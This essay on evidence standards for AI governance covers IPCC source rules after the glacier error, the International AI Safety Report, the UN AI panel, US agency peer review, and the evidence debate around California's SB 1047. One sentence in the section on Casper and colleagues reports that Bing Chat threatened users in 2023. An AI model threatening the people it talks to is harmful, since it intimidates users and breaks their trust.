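The organisation should name someone other than the author to receive reports of errors, because authors may be slow to accept that their work is wrong. It could promise to acknowledge each report within a week and decide on it within a month. If a reported error might affect the main conclusion, the organisation should put a notice on the document while it investigates.

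**Notice to those who cited the work.** A correction on a website won't reach an official who saved the PDF. The organisation should search for documents that cite the work and, where one relies on the mistaken passage, write to its authors. It should also write to officials it briefed, and file a correction with any public consultation it sent the work to. The Toner-Rodgers preprint shows the need for this, since two official reports had cited it before MIT disowned it. Nobody can find every reader, so it makes sense to start with people who might still act on the error.

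An organisation should withdraw a document if the main conclusion no longer holds or if it can't trust the evidence, as when South Africa's draft AI policy turned out to have fictitious references. Otherwise, a correction is enough. Under this rule, *AI 2027* needed a correction, because it claimed only that 2027 was plausible and the corrected model still gave about a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of that year. Whoever approved a document for publication should decide whether to withdraw it, with advice from an outside expert if the author disagrees. If it is withdrawn, the original web address should show who withdrew it, when and why, with a marked copy of the old text so that readers can check what it said.

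## Using unreviewed research in official assessments and rules

Officials who summarise AI research for governments often can't wait for a journal to publish a study, let alone for critics to correct it. Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades, and they tightened their rules on unreviewed sources because of a mistake about glaciers.

### A false date for the Himalayan glaciers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. In its 2007 assessment, it said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues (2010) traced the claim through its citations in *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*. The IPCC had taken it from a report by the conservation charity WWF, which had cited a New Scientist news story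 about an unpublished study. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

The assessment also projected that the glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although Himalayan glaciers cover only about 33,000. Cogley and colleagues think its writers miscopied a 1996 forecast for all the world's glaciers, which gave the year as 2350.

Some reviewers had noticed problems. One asked how 100,000 square kilometres could be left if the glaciers were going to disappear, and the authors admitted in their notes that they "missed to clarify this one". Another pointed to research suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing, and the authors replied that they couldn't get hold of it. India's government objected to an unreferenced "very drastic conclusion" in the draft summary. The authors reworded the summary but left the claim in the chapter.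 Sir Peter Williams, who helped review the IPCC's procedures, later told governments that three of 90,000 comments had identified the error, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010).

In January 2010, the IPCC (2010) conceded that the estimates were "poorly substantiated" and that its authors had not applied its procedures properly. Those procedures already required authors to review the quality and validity of every source, so the IPCC had a suitable rule but no reliable way to enforce it.

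### The IPCC's procedure for unreviewed sources

When the InterAcademy Council examined how the IPCC worked, at the request of the UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chair, some of the people it consulted wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed literature. The council disagreed. In the IPCC's 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the volume on physical science, 59% in the volume on the effects of climate change and 36% in the volume on ways to limit it. A ban on other sources would have done the most damage to the volume on limiting climate change, which was the closest to policy, because it relied on company reports, industry journals and data from energy agencies.

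At the time, authors were supposed to label unreviewed sources in the reference list. The council found few such labels and asked the IPCC to enforce the rule, give clearer guidance on judging these sources and list the kinds that authors should never use. Governments adopted a first set of changes in October 2010. The procedure as amended by the IPCC (2013) works like this:

1. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed work where it exists.
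2. They don't use blogs, social media, broadcasts or personal communications, and they generally avoid newspapers and magazines.
3. The chapter's authors review the quality and validity of every source before using it. They have extra responsibility for reports from governments, companies and research institutes.
4. If a source isn't publicly or commercially available, they send a copy to the IPCC's technical staff. Sources in other languages need an English abstract.
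5. The co-chairs in charge of the volume give these copies to any reviewer who asks.
6. The IPCC's secretariat keeps the copies after publication, in case somebody reports an error.

The same steps apply to papers that a journal is still considering. Unreviewed sources no longer carry a label, and all sources now go into one reference list, so readers have to look up each one to learn whether anybody reviewed it.

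These steps might not have stopped the glacier error. Step 2 discourages authors from citing New Scientist directly, but they could still cite WWF's report. To discover that the report relied on a magazine, they would have to do step 3 properly and trace the claim.

Step 2 would also exclude some of the best criticism in AI governance. An assessment could probably cite *AI 2027* as a research group's report, but not the blog post in which titotal showed that its timeline model didn't fit historical data. Judging each source by its methods and evidence would avoid this, though it takes longer than rejecting a whole format.

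The IPCC also has experts review the first draft of a report, and experts and governments review the second, normally for about eight weeks each time. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who can't be its authors and who make sure that the authors consider every substantive comment. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and replies. The InterAcademy Council used a record like this to work out what had gone wrong with the glacier chapter.

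Authors also have to express uncertainty in standard terms. In the 2007 assessment, "very likely" meant a probability above 90% and "likely" meant above 66%. Standard terms make statements easier to compare, but readers interpret them differently. They can also make a guess look like a calculation, as in the glacier claim, which attached a "very high" likelihood to a date that nobody had calculated.

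The IPCC's error procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. If the authors deny an error, at least three people investigate, at least one of them from outside the chapter's author team. If they can't settle it, the chair appoints three or more independent experts. If the experts can't settle it either, the IPCC publishes a "contested erratum", in which it describes the alleged error and states that the dispute is unresolved. A small AI institute could do the same when an author and a critic can't agree.

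All this takes years. A journal must also accept a paper by a set deadline for it to count in the current assessment, according to an IPCC newsletter. A similarly strict deadline would exclude much of the evidence on current AI models. In March 2026, governments postponed a review of the IPCC's procedures to future sessions.

### The International AI Safety Report

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the UK. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

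Independent experts write the report and control its content. Their reviewers include a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, along with people from AI companies and civil society. Unlike at the IPCC, governments don't approve a summary line by line, which saves time and gives them less opportunity to soften the findings. However, the writers don't publish reviewers' comments with their replies, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer spotted a mistake that the writers ignored.

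The International AI Safety Report uses preprints and company reports because a report limited to journal articles would be badly out of date. The 2025 edition lists signs of a good source, such as clearly described methods, an honest account of its limitations and a fair discussion of objections. Its reference list puts an asterisk next to work published by AI companies and preprints with at least half their authors from such companies. Readers can see where a company may be reporting on its own products, but the asterisk doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the work.

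The report describes uncertainty in ordinary language and explains where experts disagree. This is reasonable when there is too little data to estimate a probability, but nobody can later score the accuracy of a statement that something "could" happen. The field moves too fast for a yearly report, so the team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

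The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its first 40 members in February 2026. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main job is to summarize existing research each year in a report that is relevant to policy but doesn't recommend particular policies.

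The founding resolution covers the panel's membership and duties in some detail but has no guidance on judging preprints or answering reviewers. Disclosing conflicts of interest wouldn't have prevented the glacier error, which came from poor checking, so the panel also needs working rules on sources.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel, under its founding resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
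| Who writes | Experts, mostly nominated by governments and observer organisations | Independent experts led by a chair | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly |
| Who reviews | Experts, then experts and governments | Government nominees, companies, civil society and other experts | No procedure specified |
| Reviewers' comments | Published with the authors' replies | Not published | No procedure specified |
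| Unreviewed sources | Allowed after a quality check, except blogs and some other formats; no label | Allowed if they show signs of quality; an asterisk for company work | No rule specified |
| Uncertainty | Standard terms for confidence and probability | Ordinary language, with disagreements explained | No scale specified |
| How often | Every six or seven years, with special reports between | About once a year, with updates | Once a year |

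### How US agencies vet science

International assessments inform governments, but a US agency that writes a rule may have to defend its evidence in court. The White House has issued two documents on how agencies should vet science.

The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued a bulletin on peer review in December 2004. It requires agencies to get peer review before they publish scientific information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important policies or business decisions. Agencies can usually choose the form of review. The requirements are stricter for scientific assessments that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that are especially novel or controversial. Their reviewers generally have to come from outside the agency, and the agency must publish the reviewers' report and its own response.

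Under the bulletin, a study may still need further review after a journal has published it. This is sensible because journal reviewers miss many errors.

The duty applies to information the agency itself publishes, so members of the public can cite whatever they like in comments on a proposed rule. Preprints made up nearly half of the research citations in Tran and colleagues' sample of comments on AI. An agency that wants to base its own scientific assessment on one of those preprints may need to commission a review first.

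Critics of the bulletin worried that it would delay health and safety rules and give the White House more power over agency scientists. They objected most strongly to a 2003 draft that would have kept many agency-funded researchers from serving as reviewers. Academics depend on agency grants more often than industry scientists do, so the restriction could have tilted reviews towards industry. The final version was more flexible.

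The second document is Executive Order 14303, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which President Trump signed in May 2025. Tran and colleagues note that his administration had withdrawn a 2021 Biden memorandum that also promised decisions based on the best available science. Few scientists would object to the order's standards for science, which include reproducibility, transparency, openness about error and uncertainty, and freedom from conflicts of interest.

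Many scientists objected to who enforces the order. Each agency's head designates a senior appointee to handle alleged violations, and critics fear that political appointees will use the order to discard findings they dislike. Another objection is that good evidence can be impossible to reproduce. Researchers can't repeat a chemical disaster or rerun a test on an AI model that its developer has withdrawn. They can still publish the AI test's prompts, outputs and scoring method so that others can check the analysis.

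The order also discourages agencies from relying on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios unless the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the decision. This could matter a lot for AI because experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are unlikely.

### Does regulation need more evidence first?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI makes evidence harder to get. It partly replies to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, which argues that evidence for the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard. The 2024 article proposes classifying the risks, studying how much AI adds to each, classifying possible policies, and planning which policies would suit different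 circumstances.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, fixed Bing Chat after it threatened users in 2023 but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they can miss subtle social harms. And a good record can mislead when the danger is a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

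They also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research and promoted doubts about the science for years to delay regulation. This shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that a particular demand is insincere. The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because the evidence that smoking kills was already strong by the mid-1960s, while the evidence on catastrophic risks from AI is still limited.

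Casper and colleagues add that the article didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name them. Readers should have had this information, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, for example by banning a product, while process rules govern how they do it, such as by requiring them to keep records. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

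The paper lists 15 goals, nearly all of them process rules, such as registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and getting independent risk assessments. By the paper's count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of the goals and the United States met only one, because it had an AI safety institute. No country the paper examined let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors.

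The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's high standard applies to policies that commit a government heavily, and a duty to register a model commits it to very little. Bommasani and Casper both helped write the International AI Safety Report. The California report that Bommasani worked on supports transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which are all on Casper's list.

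The cost of process rules is still disputed. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is that some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for registration, but the same claim is less convincing for independent risk assessments, which require paid experts and access to confidential systems. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do many of these things, but a smaller company may not have planned for the cost.

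### Reproducibility as a third position

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want better evidence rather than more evidence. They recommend that AI researchers register their hypotheses and methods before running an experiment, use larger samples, and publish negative results. In AI, larger samples often need only more computing power, which governments could provide.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams take their main warning from economics. In 2010, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt" in a conference issue of the *American Economic Review* that didn't go through the journal's normal peer review. The paper reported that economies grew more slowly once debt passed certain levels, and politicians cited it in favour of spending cuts. Other economists later found missing data and calculation errors, and Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams report that a corrected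 analysis found no common pattern across countries.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams overstate the paper's influence when they mention an argument that eurozone governments used it to support a treaty limiting public debt to 60% of GDP. The EU had adopted that limit in 1992, so the paper could only have strengthened the case for an existing rule.

Waiting for journal publication wouldn't ensure that findings are reliable either. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a project that tried to repeat 100 studies from three prestigious psychology journals. Only 36% of the repeat studies found a significant effect in the same direction as the original. Officials should usually place more trust in a preprint that two independent teams have confirmed than in a peer-reviewed study that nobody has repeated.

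However, repeating studies takes time, and preregistration can make a project longer. If a government refused to act on findings until someone had reproduced them, a company could delay a rule by withholding the access that other researchers need. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams accept that AI governance has to react to events. They want governments to demand higher standards from researchers, but they don't propose that governments ignore every finding that hasn't been reproduced.

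### Testing the arguments on SB 1047

Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024 is a good test because both signing the bill and waiting had drawbacks. The bill would have required developers of the largest and most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Casper and colleagues quote Newsom as saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

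| Part of the bill | Cost of acting in 2024 | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, safety plans and audits | Paperwork and auditors' fees, some of them for harmless models | Officials don't learn about incidents that companies keep quiet |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Developers may hold back useful models because the standard is vague | A dangerous model may reach the public |

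Bommasani's group has the better argument about the ban. The ban was a serious restriction, and nobody could say with much confidence how likely a model was to cause a catastrophe. Even Casper and colleagues would accept that as a reason to postpone the ban, though not necessarily a decisive one.

Casper's side has the better argument on the reporting duties. Officials didn't need proof of catastrophic risk to justify asking companies what had gone wrong, and the answers would have helped them decide about the ban. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, includes incident reporting and whistleblower protection but no such ban on release. It took effect in January 2026, so California went about a year longer without mandatory reports than it would have under SB 1047. It is hard to say how much the delay mattered, because nobody outside the companies knows what the reports would have contained.

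Waiting didn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The best trials of whether AI helps novices with biology appeared only in 2026, and their results were mixed, so a governor who insisted on a clear answer before acting still wouldn't have one. Stricter reproducibility standards would have made such trials more reliable, but they couldn't have produced one in time for the 2024 decision.

Newsom couldn't approve the reporting duties and veto the ban, because he had to accept or reject the bill as a whole. Legislators who want both could put them in separate bills, so that weak evidence for a ban doesn't also delay the reports that would improve that evidence.
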